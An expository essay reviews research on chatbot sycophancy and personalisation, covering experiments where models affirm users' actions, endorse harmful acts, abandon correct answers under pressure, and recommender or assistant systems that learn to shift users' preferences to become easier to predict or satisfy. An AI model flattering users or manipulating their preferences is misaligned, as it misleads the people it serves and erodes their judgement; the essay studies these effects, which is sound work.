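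Justified agreement is hardest to tell from unjustified agreement in quarrels, because there is rarely a fact that settles who is right. One check is to describe the same quarrel to a model twice, once from each side. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did this with 1,591 quarrels and GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. With no special instructions, the model cleared both parties of blame in 25% of the quarrels. This rose to 63% when it was told to please the user and fell to 19% when it was told to be accurate. Some quarrels are nobody's fault, so even a fair judge would sometimes clear both parties.

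### A real quarrel, discussed with a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common social sycophancy is. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, 11,587 prompts in which users described something they had done or might do. The models affirmed the user's action 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved of the act 47% of the time.

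The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers chose posts that readers had condemned. The percentages also leave out replies that neither approved nor disapproved outright. The typical model took a side on only 885 of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice.

The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. About half of the chatbots were sycophantic, endorsing users' actions about as often as commercial products do, and the rest were not. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit dilemmas and read a single reply, which either approved of their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers who had disapproved. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they thought they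 were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

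The figures are differences between people who got sycophantic replies and people who did not. They are smallest for real conflicts, where participants already had a view, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short chat. The percentages imply that participants rated themselves at about 4.1 on average after the non-sycophantic chat and 5.1 after the sycophantic one.

A warm, human-like style made no clear difference to either rating, and neither did labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Participants also trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) put the difference in rated quality at 9%. They also found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view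 less often, which may partly explain why users felt less need to apologise.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the experiments had no group that made up its mind without a chatbot. The non-sycophantic replies to the imagined dilemmas told people they were in the wrong, which presumably made them less sure of themselves. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from criticism rather than agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party more or consider that party's perspective less. Blaming someone else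 is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But they suggest that agreement has a smaller effect when it is compared with neutral replies than with criticism.

Political opinions show a similar pattern. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. After brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. But Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models did not change attitudes in these experiments, and that models explicitly told to agree or disagree changed them only sometimes. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them.

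Participants who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic. This result comes closest to personality of all those from single conversations, but it is a change in self-concept, because a few minutes of agreement with someone's political opinion doesn't make them more empathetic.

### Why a rational person grows surer without learning anything

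*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that these effects can occur without vanity. A person who reasons perfectly but misunderstands where the evidence comes from will also become too sure of their beliefs.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. If the evidence is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the odds between them should shift by a factor of three. The argument has four steps:

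1. A person sees some evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells the assistant what it is.
2. The assistant replies with a further example, which it has chosen because it fits the hypothesis.
3. The person takes the example for a fair sample of the world and updates on it correctly.
4. The hypothesis predicted the example well, so the person becomes surer of it. But the assistant would have found a fitting example whether or not the hypothesis was true.

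Suppose, for example, that a number game has a hidden rule that allows certain sets of three different numbers from 1 to 20, written in ascending order. A player sees 2-4-6 and considers two rules, which he thinks are equally likely: "any even numbers" and "even numbers going up by two". The first rule allows 120 sets and the second allows only 8. The player guesses the second rule, but the first is the true one.

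A sycophantic assistant now shows him 8-10-12. If the assistant had drawn this set at random from those the rule allows, its probability would be 1 in 8 under his guess and 1 in 120 under the other rule. This shifts the odds by a factor of 15 in favour of his guess, so he is 94% sure of it. After 14-16-18, correct arithmetic makes him 99.6% sure of a guess that is wrong.

If the assistant had drawn sets at random from the true rule, 112 of the 120 (2-8-14, for example) would have refuted his guess, so he would have had a 93% chance of finding out he was wrong after one example. If he had known that the assistant picks examples to suit him, he would have realised that 8-10-12 was equally likely under both rules, since it fits both. The factor would have been 1, so he would have stayed at 50%.

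Batista and Griffiths also prove a result about a whole population of such people. If each person's guess is a random draw from their current beliefs, then

average belief in a hypothesis after the assistant's example = average belief before it

In the number game, half of the players guess "any even numbers" and half guess "going up by two". After one example chosen to fit their guess, the first half give the true rule a probability of about 94% on average, and the second half about 6%. The two groups started with identical beliefs and now disagree sharply, but the average across all players is still 50%, so a survey of the average alone would show no change.

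In this model, people become more certain of a guess that doesn't change. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a second formal model, in which the user responds to each validation with a bolder version of the idea, so the belief also becomes more extreme.

### The number game with real players

Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play a version of the game with GPT-5.1. Everyone first saw the set 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, players stated their guess at the rule and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds the chatbot showed them a new set, and the researchers varied how it chose that set.

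| How the chatbot chose the next set | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions (default GPT) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

Default GPT had almost the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm the player's guess. Players who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as those who used default GPT. They also lost most of their confidence, which was appropriate because most of them had just seen their guess fail.

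A fifth group played with a chatbot that enthusiastically praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sets to show. Of these players, 11.8% found the rule, no fewer than in the default group. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style made no difference, and suggests that the choice of examples does more harm than the praise.

The confidence results are stronger than the discovery results. Only the random condition had a clearly higher discovery rate than the others, and the gap between the confirming and contradicting sets (8.4% against 14.1%) could be due to chance. A larger share of players quit the random condition before giving a final rating (16% against 2% in the confirming condition), which may have distorted the average. The rise of 5.4 points on a 100-point scale is also small, and it came from a game that took about five minutes with nothing at stake.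 Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that beliefs about politics or one's own life may respond differently because people hold them more firmly.

The cautious man's conversations resemble the game in that he will hardly notice what the assistant leaves out. When he asks whether a variable-rate mortgage is dangerous, it can truthfully list five people who lost their homes without mentioning the much larger number who saved money.

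### An agreeable assistant that moderates

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how sycophancy affects actual choices and found that it moved people away from the direction they already leaned, which is the opposite of what everything so far suggests.

The 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to divide money between a savings account and a stock market fund, how much to give a stranger, or how much tax somebody owes. Most of the decisions affected their pay. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone, some after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes, and the rest after talking to a chatbot that was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Decisions were assigned to these three groups at random.

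The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, but it brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher figure and people who leaned towards a lower one ended up 1.03 SD apart. Talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 SD, about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even marginal evidence of amplification.

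The more sycophantic version raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%, and the gap was then about the same as without a chatbot. More agreement therefore removed the moderating effect, as the theory predicts, but did not cause amplification.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased adviser brings up things the user hadn't thought of. The cautious man already knows why he prefers the savings account, so a sixth argument for it changes little, but he may not have heard a good argument for the fund. This is plausible because the ordinary chatbot also made people 0.12 SD more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of the three aspects of sycophancy the researchers measured, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how people's choices changed, and flattery was the weakest predictor.

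The effect on certainty differed from the effect on choices. People were surer of their decisions after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which is reasonable if they had learned something. But the more sycophantic version increased certainty further while improving accuracy less. An assistant can leave a person's choice unchanged and still make them surer of it, much as in the number game. A study of amplification that measured only choices would miss this.

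The result surprised many researchers. Of the 249 who predicted the outcome, 82% expected conversations with a sycophantic chatbot to drive choices apart. The result is probably not limited to the models tested (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), because when the study team sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, about two thirds were less sycophantic than those two.

Conlon and Schwardmann's study doesn't show that agreement is harmless, because its tasks were mostly impersonal, such as deciding how much water an imaginary farmer should save. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, by contrast, people discussed their own behaviour towards someone they knew. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy may be more powerful where identity or ego is involved. But their study compares people with a chatbot to people without one, which is necessary for testing amplification, and it covers far more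 kinds of decision than any of the others.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain studied what users think of an assistant that resists them. They wrote instructions to create three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, one accurate, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic, and left a fourth without special instructions. They first tested how well each version stuck to correct answers while a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

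| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Discussions after which the user's opinion was stronger | Discussions after which the user's confidence was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants rated the accurate version lower on a five-point scale, giving it 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. They also trusted it less than the default. Its tone may partly explain these ratings, since its instructions also told it to skip unnecessary praise and be brief. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of disagreement from those of tone.

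Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, whichever version people used. The accurate version was more likely than the default to lower people's confidence, though the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Among the other three, the more sycophantic versions did not strengthen opinions more than the less sycophantic ones. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the finished emails were about equally good.

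Users do not seem to want unlimited agreement either. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, though they did not say its advice was more useful.

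These results are compatible if people like roughly the amount of agreement that current assistants give, preferring it to less but gaining little from more. Ratings would then keep assistants sycophantic but give developers no strong reason to make them more so.

### From one quarrel to a trait

Certainty about one quarrel becomes a personality trait only if it lasts and spreads to other situations. Suppose a cautious man argues with his wife about a holiday, and an assistant convinces him that he was right. The extra certainty would have to carry over to his next argument, about something else. It would also have to affect how he behaves with his wife when no assistant is involved, and persist even after she has proved him wrong a few times. Eventually his friends would describe him as a man who never admits a mistake.

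How much repetition matters depends mainly on how quickly each effect fades. If every conversation adds an amount a, and a fraction f of what has built up remains by the next one, then the total after n conversations is

total = a(1 − fⁿ) / (1 − f)

With twelve conversations, the total effect is about 2a if half of the effect survives each gap between conversations, and about 7.2a if nine tenths survives. If none survives, the total is a, however often he talks to the assistant. A single-session experiment measures a but gives no information about f, the fraction that survives each gap.

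Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, long enough to give some idea of whether certainty carries over from one topic to the next. Participants had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none. They picked from topics that invited bad decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the twelve sessions, and was not clearly higher than among those with the neutral one. It should have risen steadily if certainty carried over between topics.

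Two other measures were closer to lasting characteristics. At the end of the study, intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one may be wrong, differed by only 0.01 SD between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People's ratings of themselves relative to the average person differed by 0.06 SD, well within the range of chance. Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings right after a conversation. The simplest explanation is that such effects fade, although the comparison with a neutral chatbot may also have made the difference smaller.

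This is fairly good evidence against rapid accumulation, but the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and stored profiles can make models much more agreeable. People also discussed a new topic each time, whereas the cautious man may ask about the same mortgage every evening for a month. Repeated agreement about one matter could strengthen a person's attitude to it without affecting anything else.

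Some effects lasted through the three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot came to feel almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. They were a little less satisfied with their social contacts than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), and they less strongly preferred advice from friends and family to advice from the chatbot. They still spent as much time with others as before. If dissatisfaction eventually led people to consult friends and family less, the restoring pull in the loop model would weaken, even if the assistant's agreement had not changed anyone's certainty.

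If constant agreement made everyone surer of being right by the same amount, it would not amplify their personalities, even if the effect lasted. The evidence suggests the effect is fairly uniform. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effects remained after they accounted for personality, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, agreeable people responded much like everyone else. Agreement can make people more different from one another only when it follows leanings that differ, as it would with the cautious man and the gambler. Conlon and Schwardmann measured that case directly, for single decisions, and found moderation.

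None of these studies tested whether personality traits changed, and three weeks would have been too short for a good test. If Ibrahim and colleagues' four groups were about equal in size, and scores on a trait questionnaire correlated at .8 between the start and the end, a comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 SD or more. The average trait normally takes more than six years to change that much.

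## Systems that learn a user's goals and act on them

Many assistants act for their users, for example by planning a week, answering routine emails or booking a table. To do this without asking about every detail, an assistant must estimate what a person wants from what they say and do, which is called goal inference. Goal inference could change people even if the assistant never flattered them.

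The argument that such systems make people more extreme has four premises:

1. The system infers a user's goals from the user's past behaviour.
2. It acts on its best estimate of those goals.
3. Its actions shape what the user does next.
4. The system treats that new behaviour as confirmation of its estimate.

If all four conditions hold, someone who usually chose one thing ends up always choosing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each of the system's decisions can look sensible when it is made.

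### Seventy evenings of work and thirty of leisure

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, gives the example of a hypothetical viewer who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that knows nothing else predicts the next film most accurately by choosing romance every time, which is right 70% of the time. Choosing at random in the viewer's own proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A system rewarded for accurate predictions therefore never suggests an action film.

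Even when a system accounts for each film's popularity, the ten films that the viewer in the example is most likely to choose are all romances. From a large public collection of film ratings, Steck estimates that viewers are about 2.1 times as likely to choose the top film in a genre as the tenth. This viewer prefers romance by 2.33 to 1 (70 ÷ 30), so they are slightly more likely to choose the tenth romance film than the top action film. Someone who watched romance 65% of the time would get at least one action film, so a small difference in taste can determine whether a list includes both genres.

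The same thing can happen with a calendar. Suppose a freelance translator has spent 70 of her last 100 free evenings on extra work and 30 on leisure, and she lets an assistant plan the next hundred. It schedules work for all of them. If she follows the plan, her record shows work on 170 of 200 evenings, or 85%, and after another hundred planned the same way it shows 90%. The assistant's estimate of her preference for work has risen, although all the new evidence comes from evenings it planned itself.

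In the loop model, this is exaggeration. If an assistant that knew nothing about her would split the evenings equally, she departs from that default by 20 percentage points and the assistant by 50, a mirroring ratio of 2.5. The assistant can reach that ratio just by habitually choosing the likelier option, without a dramatic tone or strong opinions.

### Does the system have to act on its best guess?

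Designers can avoid this premise more easily than the others, because a system that is unsure can ask the user. Researchers study this arrangement under the names assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) describes it as a setting in which the user defines success and the system can check an action with the user before taking it.

Whether the system should ask depends on how unsure it is. Suppose a wrongly planned evening is a loss of 1 unit to the translator and a question is a loss of q. Planning work without asking gives her an average loss of 0.3, because it is the wrong plan on three evenings in ten. A system that tries to minimise her losses will therefore ask whenever q is below 0.3. Once her record shows 85% work, it will ask only if q is below 0.15, and at 95% only if q is below 0.05. If the assistant's own plans produced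 that record, the record is a bad reason to stop asking. Asking therefore protects her best in the first weeks, before the loop has had much effect. The protection fades later unless the system discounts evidence it helped create.

The system could also keep the mixture without asking, if it understood why she has one. She may work on 70% of evenings because she values both work and leisure and tires of each. Let w be the number of evenings out of ten that she works and l the number she has off, and suppose that

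value of the plan = 0.7 ln(w) + 0.3 ln(l)

The logarithm (ln) makes each additional evening of the same kind worth less than the one before. The best plan is then seven evenings of work and three of leisure, and a plan with no leisure is as bad as a plan can be. A system with this model of her could act on its best estimate every time without making her more extreme. Choosing the likelier option makes her more extreme only when the system predicts each evening separately.

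Steck proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing why people like variety. After the recommender has scored the films, a further step picks the list that maximises

(1 − λ) × total score − λ × mismatch with the viewer's past proportions

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the proportions count. The measure of mismatch is stricter about small interests. If someone watches a genre 2% of the time, a list with 1% of it counts as a bigger error than a list with 49% of a genre they watch 50% of the time. The method should keep a viewer's minor interests on the list, at some cost in accuracy.

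A list that matches a user's past proportions also tends to preserve them. Steck acknowledges that calibration alone won't help a viewer out of a filter bubble, and suggests blending the viewer's own proportions with a broader mix, such as the average of all users. If that average were an equal split with a weight of 20%, the translator's target would fall from 70% work to 66%. The same data can therefore produce an assistant that exaggerates her leaning by maximising accuracy, mirrors it by matching her proportions, or moderates it by blending in the average. The developer chooses among these, perhaps without realising that the choice affects anything besides accuracy.

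### Does the user's behaviour confirm the guess?

If the translator overrules the plan on half of the evenings when she would rather not work, work makes up 85% of her new evenings instead of 100%. If she overrules it every time, the share stays at 70%. Correction works only when she makes the effort, and she may well be tired on the evenings when she most needs to.

A change in her behaviour may also leave her wishes unchanged. If the assistant broke down in December and she immediately went back to working 70 evenings in 100, the year would have changed only her schedule. Her leaning towards work grows stronger, in the sense that matters for personality, only if her wishes follow her behaviour. Suppose they do, and each month the share of evenings on which she wants to work moves a tenth of the way (an invented figure) towards the share on which she actually worked. If she overrules half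 of the unwanted plans, her wish for leisure shrinks by 5% a month, from 30% of evenings to about 16% after a year. If she never overrules any, it falls to about 8%. To keep it at 30%, she would have to overrule every unwanted plan, unless something else in her life, such as friends who expect her on Fridays, counteracted the change.

A developer could weaken the last premise by not letting the system learn from its own plans. The system could leave one evening in ten free and estimate the user's goals from those evenings alone. Her choices on those evenings would reflect what she wanted, but the system would learn slowly, since a hundred evenings would include only ten free ones, and an estimate from ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A company that competes on how quickly its assistant gets to know people may not want to accept that delay.

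A few good questions could reveal more about a person's deeper preferences than a calendar or months of watching. Branwen argues that records of daily life soon stop being informative about these preferences, because people spend little time doing unusual things or answering strange hypothetical questions. But in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) expect explicit feedback ratings to reinforce selection bias more than silent inference does, through feedback loops that amplify a person's preferences. They expect silent inference to make profiling more likely.

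Asking again later may not help either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a person whose preferences have already shifted may confirm the new ones. If the translator says after a year that she wants to work every evening, she may be telling the truth. The assistant would then have an accurate picture of her, but it would have helped shape the preference she reports.

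### Which goals should the system learn?

"What the user wants" can mean several things, and the argument about hardening applies better to some of them than to others. Suppose a manager has sent sharp replies in 80 of her last 100 disputes at work, but a month ago she told her AI assistant that she wanted to become less combative. Now a supplier misses a deadline, and she types, "Tell him he's useless."

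An assistant that follows a user's revealed preferences, meaning those she shows in her behaviour, will draft a sharp email, and so will one that follows her latest instruction. She will probably approve the draft because it sounds like her, which will bring the number of sharp replies on her record to 81. An assistant that follows what she said last month will write something firm but civil.

Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call her wish to be less combative a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have or act on. A system that serves only her first-order desires, such as the urge to insult the supplier, is likely to entrench her temper, while one that serves the second-order desire could moderate it.

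Second-order desires are hard to infer from behaviour because people often fail to act on them. The evidence that the manager wants to change may be an apology sent on Friday morning, or three angry drafts that she deleted. A system that learns only from sent emails will miss the drafts, and it may classify the apology as an unrelated polite email. It is much easier to let her say how she wants to change and to keep that statement separate from the record of what she usually does.

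Still, an assistant shouldn't always put the higher-order wish first. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. She may be having a weak moment, or she may have changed her mind after thinking it over, and she would say the same thing in either case. The manager could likewise decide that her bluntness was justified and that the wish to be gentler had come from her boss. If the assistant kept holding her to that wish, it would be enforcing her boss's idea of how she should behave.

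One reasonable compromise is to let users set rules in advance. The manager could ask the assistant to show her a civil draft beside the sharp one, or to hold angry emails for ten minutes, and she could cancel either rule with a day's notice. The notice period would keep one bad day from undoing her resolution while still letting her change her mind after reflection. This doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow her resolution or her wishes in the moment, and perhaps nothing does. Carroll and colleagues note that their mathematical framework can only indirectly express people's wishes about how their preferences should change, and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes explicitly would better capture which influences are legitimate.

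### The incentive to change the user

In the cases so far, the assistant has changed people by misreading them or by reading them too crudely, but a system that understands its users perfectly could also change them. If training rewards a system for predicting or satisfying its users, it can improve its score by serving them better or by making them easier to predict or satisfy. The second method causes a preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants caused by the system serving them.

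*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated a news service. Showing an article to one type of user made that type more interested in the article's topic, and users came back more often when the top article suited them better. An ordinary recommender learned to predict clicks. In other runs, 20 recommenders learned side by side, and a selection step regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The selected recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further.

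Selection can have this effect even though no single recommender plans ahead, because it compares recommenders after a stretch of time. By then, a recommender whose earlier choices happened to make its users more predictable will score well, and the selection step copies it. A company does something similar when it tests several versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users are happiest after three months.

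Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of changing users into the simulation, so the result shows that the training method can lead recommenders to exploit that possibility more, not that real users are this easy to change. The selected recommenders also caused larger shifts than ordinary ones of equal accuracy only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, they caused smaller shifts, apparently because weak systems couldn't exploit the opportunity, so this limit may matter less as systems improve. The researchers proposed rotating recommenders between different groups of users, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple tests but not in the news simulation.

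There is good reason to think this incentive would make people more extreme if the system is scored on its predictions. The easiest way to make a person more predictable is usually to push them further in the direction they already lean. If someone chooses work with probability p and the system knows nothing else, its best possible accuracy is p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The translator now works on 70% of evenings, so the system can predict her choice 70% of the time. Getting her to work on 95% of evenings would raise its accuracy to 95%. Getting her to work on only 5% would raise it just as much, but would require a much larger change in her behavior.

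A system trained to satisfy people could instead push them towards wanting whatever is easy to provide. In another version of Alice's story, Carroll and colleagues suppose that training rewards her assistant for her future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables, so it supports her usual diet, and she ends up truly content. Such a system might reinforce an old habit, as it does here, but it could equally lead many users to share simpler and cheaper tastes.

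In the news simulation, nearly all the users eventually belonged to a single type, mainly because the others used the service less and less. Researchers studying real assistants could mistake this kind of departure for personality change. If cautious people stay and bold ones leave, the remaining users are more cautious on average, although nobody has changed. A study would need to follow everyone who started, including those who quit.

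### Whose judgement should count?

A developer may not be able to remove the incentive by choosing a better training target. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets and found that each one either rewards influence that people might not want or leaves the system able to do very little. In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more.

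In the example, the original Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, and the believing Bob rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them for three rounds gives −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives in each round will convert him. Over two rounds the total would be 0, the same as doing nothing. The table gives the best policy under four of the targets.

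| Whose rating counts | Best policy if Bob starts as a non-believer | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him | His early objection is outvoted by his later approval |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him | His early objection doesn't count at all |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone | If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one |
| Every Bob there could be | Leave him alone | The system can act only if no version of him would rather it didn't |

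Going by Bob's initial ratings leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, although it looks like the safest option. If Bob begins as a believer and later loses interest by chance, the system will try to make him a believer again, because that is what he would have wanted at the start. They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he might have come to question them without it. For a person with a pronounced trait, a fixed target like this works against change in either direction, so it could keep the manager combative without making her more so.

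Making systems short-sighted doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change somebody, but it may favour clickbait because the loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, but it also makes slow influence worthwhile. The examples are deliberately simple and show what a training target would reward, not what current assistants do to their users. However, Carroll and colleagues think that standard training on human ratings resembles the second row of the table, since people judge a reply after it has had the chance to persuade them. They regard sycophancy as the kind of result to expect from this.

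### Systems that extend the user

The post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes that a language model should predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources, rather than act as a separate assistant. Asked for an essay on the American Civil War, for example, it would predict the essay that user would write after several hours of research. "Amplifier" here refers to what people can get done, not to their traits, so ideally users would achieve more in their own style and otherwise stay as they are.

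The case for such systems is mainly about safety. An assistant has to play a helpful character that exists nowhere else, so its training doesn't settle how that character would behave in an unfamiliar situation. It is much clearer what it means to predict what a user would write in an afternoon, and the prediction can in principle be checked. Perfect autocomplete would not work against its user, because it would write only what the user would have written, and that wouldn't include a plot against themselves.

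The post concedes that the advantage weakens as the imagined situation becomes stranger. Nobody knows what an email to their manager would look like after a year of work. If the imagined user hires other people, the model has to predict them too, and some of them may be dishonest. Training by reward weakens the advantage further, because the model is then hardly predicting anyone.

The effect on personality depends on what extra time does to a person. The manager would probably calm down if she waited an hour before replying to her supplier, so an amplifier that predicted her reply after that hour would write a milder email than she would write now. The cautious man might spend the extra hour finding more things that could go wrong with his mortgage. An instruction to act as the user would with more time could therefore moderate one trait and amplify another.

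A system that always predicts a person's most likely action will also miss what they do on the other 30% of evenings. A commenter on the post raises a similar problem with its method, which used a special prompt to get Claude to drop its assistant persona. The commenter suggests that Claude may only have been pretending to drop it, and that the pretence would lack the rare outputs that give an untuned model much of its value. Those outputs matter a great deal for a writer who is usually dry and occasionally very funny. The method was useful for drafting the post itself, but the author still had to make significant edits and write some parts from scratch.

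Branwen proposes a "guardian angel", a model that learns one person's values, preferences and personality from their writing and keeps training on their corrections. It would do most of the person's routine work, screen their messages for scams and manipulation, and ask them about hard cases. Under the proposal's uncompromising principles, the model must enhance the user rather than replace them, guide them only in ways that derive from them, and help them develop their ideals and personality.

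There is a good case for such a system in the loop model, where an accurate and up-to-date mirror exerts no pull. Millions of different guardian angels might therefore preserve differences between people that a single popular assistant would wear down. Branwen also complains that current chatbots have a fixed personality which suits the average rater, and that their makers' interests differ from their users'. (Branwen has founded a company to build guardian angels, so the proposal isn't disinterested either.)

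The case depends on the copy being accurate and current. A model trained on twenty years of somebody's messages has evidence mostly about who they used to be. Continual training would help keep it current, but the new data would include behaviour the system had already influenced. Because it would screen messages and draft replies, the system would determine much of what its user reacts to and appears to have thought. Both tasks give it more opportunity to shape behaviour than the translator's calendar has.

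The principles also conflict. Branwen wants the system to be as rude as its user would be, and describes a good output as one that makes the user think "that is what I would have said—but better." For the manager, a better email might be a more cutting insult or the reply she wishes she were the sort of person to send. Her values include both standards, so copying them more accurately wouldn't settle which one the system should follow.

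Readers who replied to the proposal raised this problem in several forms. Someone addicted to sports betting might want better odds and also want to stop. Someone losing their faith or leaving a marriage might once have asked for help to stay and now ask for help to go. Some readers worried that a copy of their personality would share their blind spots and agree with nearly everything they said, and would have preferred a system that argues back. Another objection is that the words "with higher quality" hide most of the difficulty, since nobody knows how to make a copy of a person cleverer without changing its values.

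Supporters replied that users could decide how much to hand over and could help refine the system's picture of them over time. This is a fair answer for people who know what they want and check the results. It is less convincing for the manager who wants to send the email on a Thursday afternoon, because the manager is also the person who would have to correct the system. Extending the user seems to protect people well from being pulled towards an assistant's character, but poorly from their own tendencies.

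### Who sets the limits?

Kirk and colleagues ask how far anyone should be allowed to personalise a model. They present the benefits and risks as closely linked. For example, a system that respects a user's values may also reinforce the user's biases, and an unusually useful one may make people depend on it. They don't claim that fitting a model to a person leads to results the person would endorse on reflection, least of all when the system learns from cues rather than deliberate choices.

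One proposal has three levels of control, in which a lower level can't permit what a higher one forbids. At the top, the law prohibits some uses, such as generating child abuse material or incitement to genocide. Each company or developer community then sets its own limits, so one provider might allow a model with far-left or far-right views and another might not. Users decide the rest, such as the reading level, the style or what the system remembers.

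Branwen would largely remove the middle level, at least within a private system, arguing that a user's ethics are not the developer's business. Kirk's scheme is more convincing where a personalised model could harm other people, because the developer of a tool that writes abuse at scale can't reasonably treat its use as a private matter.

The two positions differ much less about the translator. An assistant that took her from working 70% of her free evenings to working all of them would break no law, and few companies would think of prohibiting it. She would have to decide whether to allow it, so this part of the scheme works only if she can see what is happening. Once a quarter, the assistant could show her how many of her free evenings she worked before it began planning them, how many she works now, and how many of those she chose to work herself.

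## How users drift towards the assistant's own character

The translator's assistant learned her habits and then exaggerated them. A rival hypothesis is that such learning barely changes an assistant's character. On this view, an assistant that knows a user is a translator may choose different examples and offer to do different tasks, but its manner stays much the same as with everyone else, so over time the users change instead. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a review of earlier research, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) describe today's popular chatbots as having one default personality, that of a friendly and helpful assistant. They argue that this single voice narrows users' beliefs and reduces cultural differences.

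The hypothesis has four premises:

1. Very many people talk to the same model, which has the same default character for all of them.
2. Adapting to a user changes that character only a little.
3. People take on some of the character of whatever they talk to.
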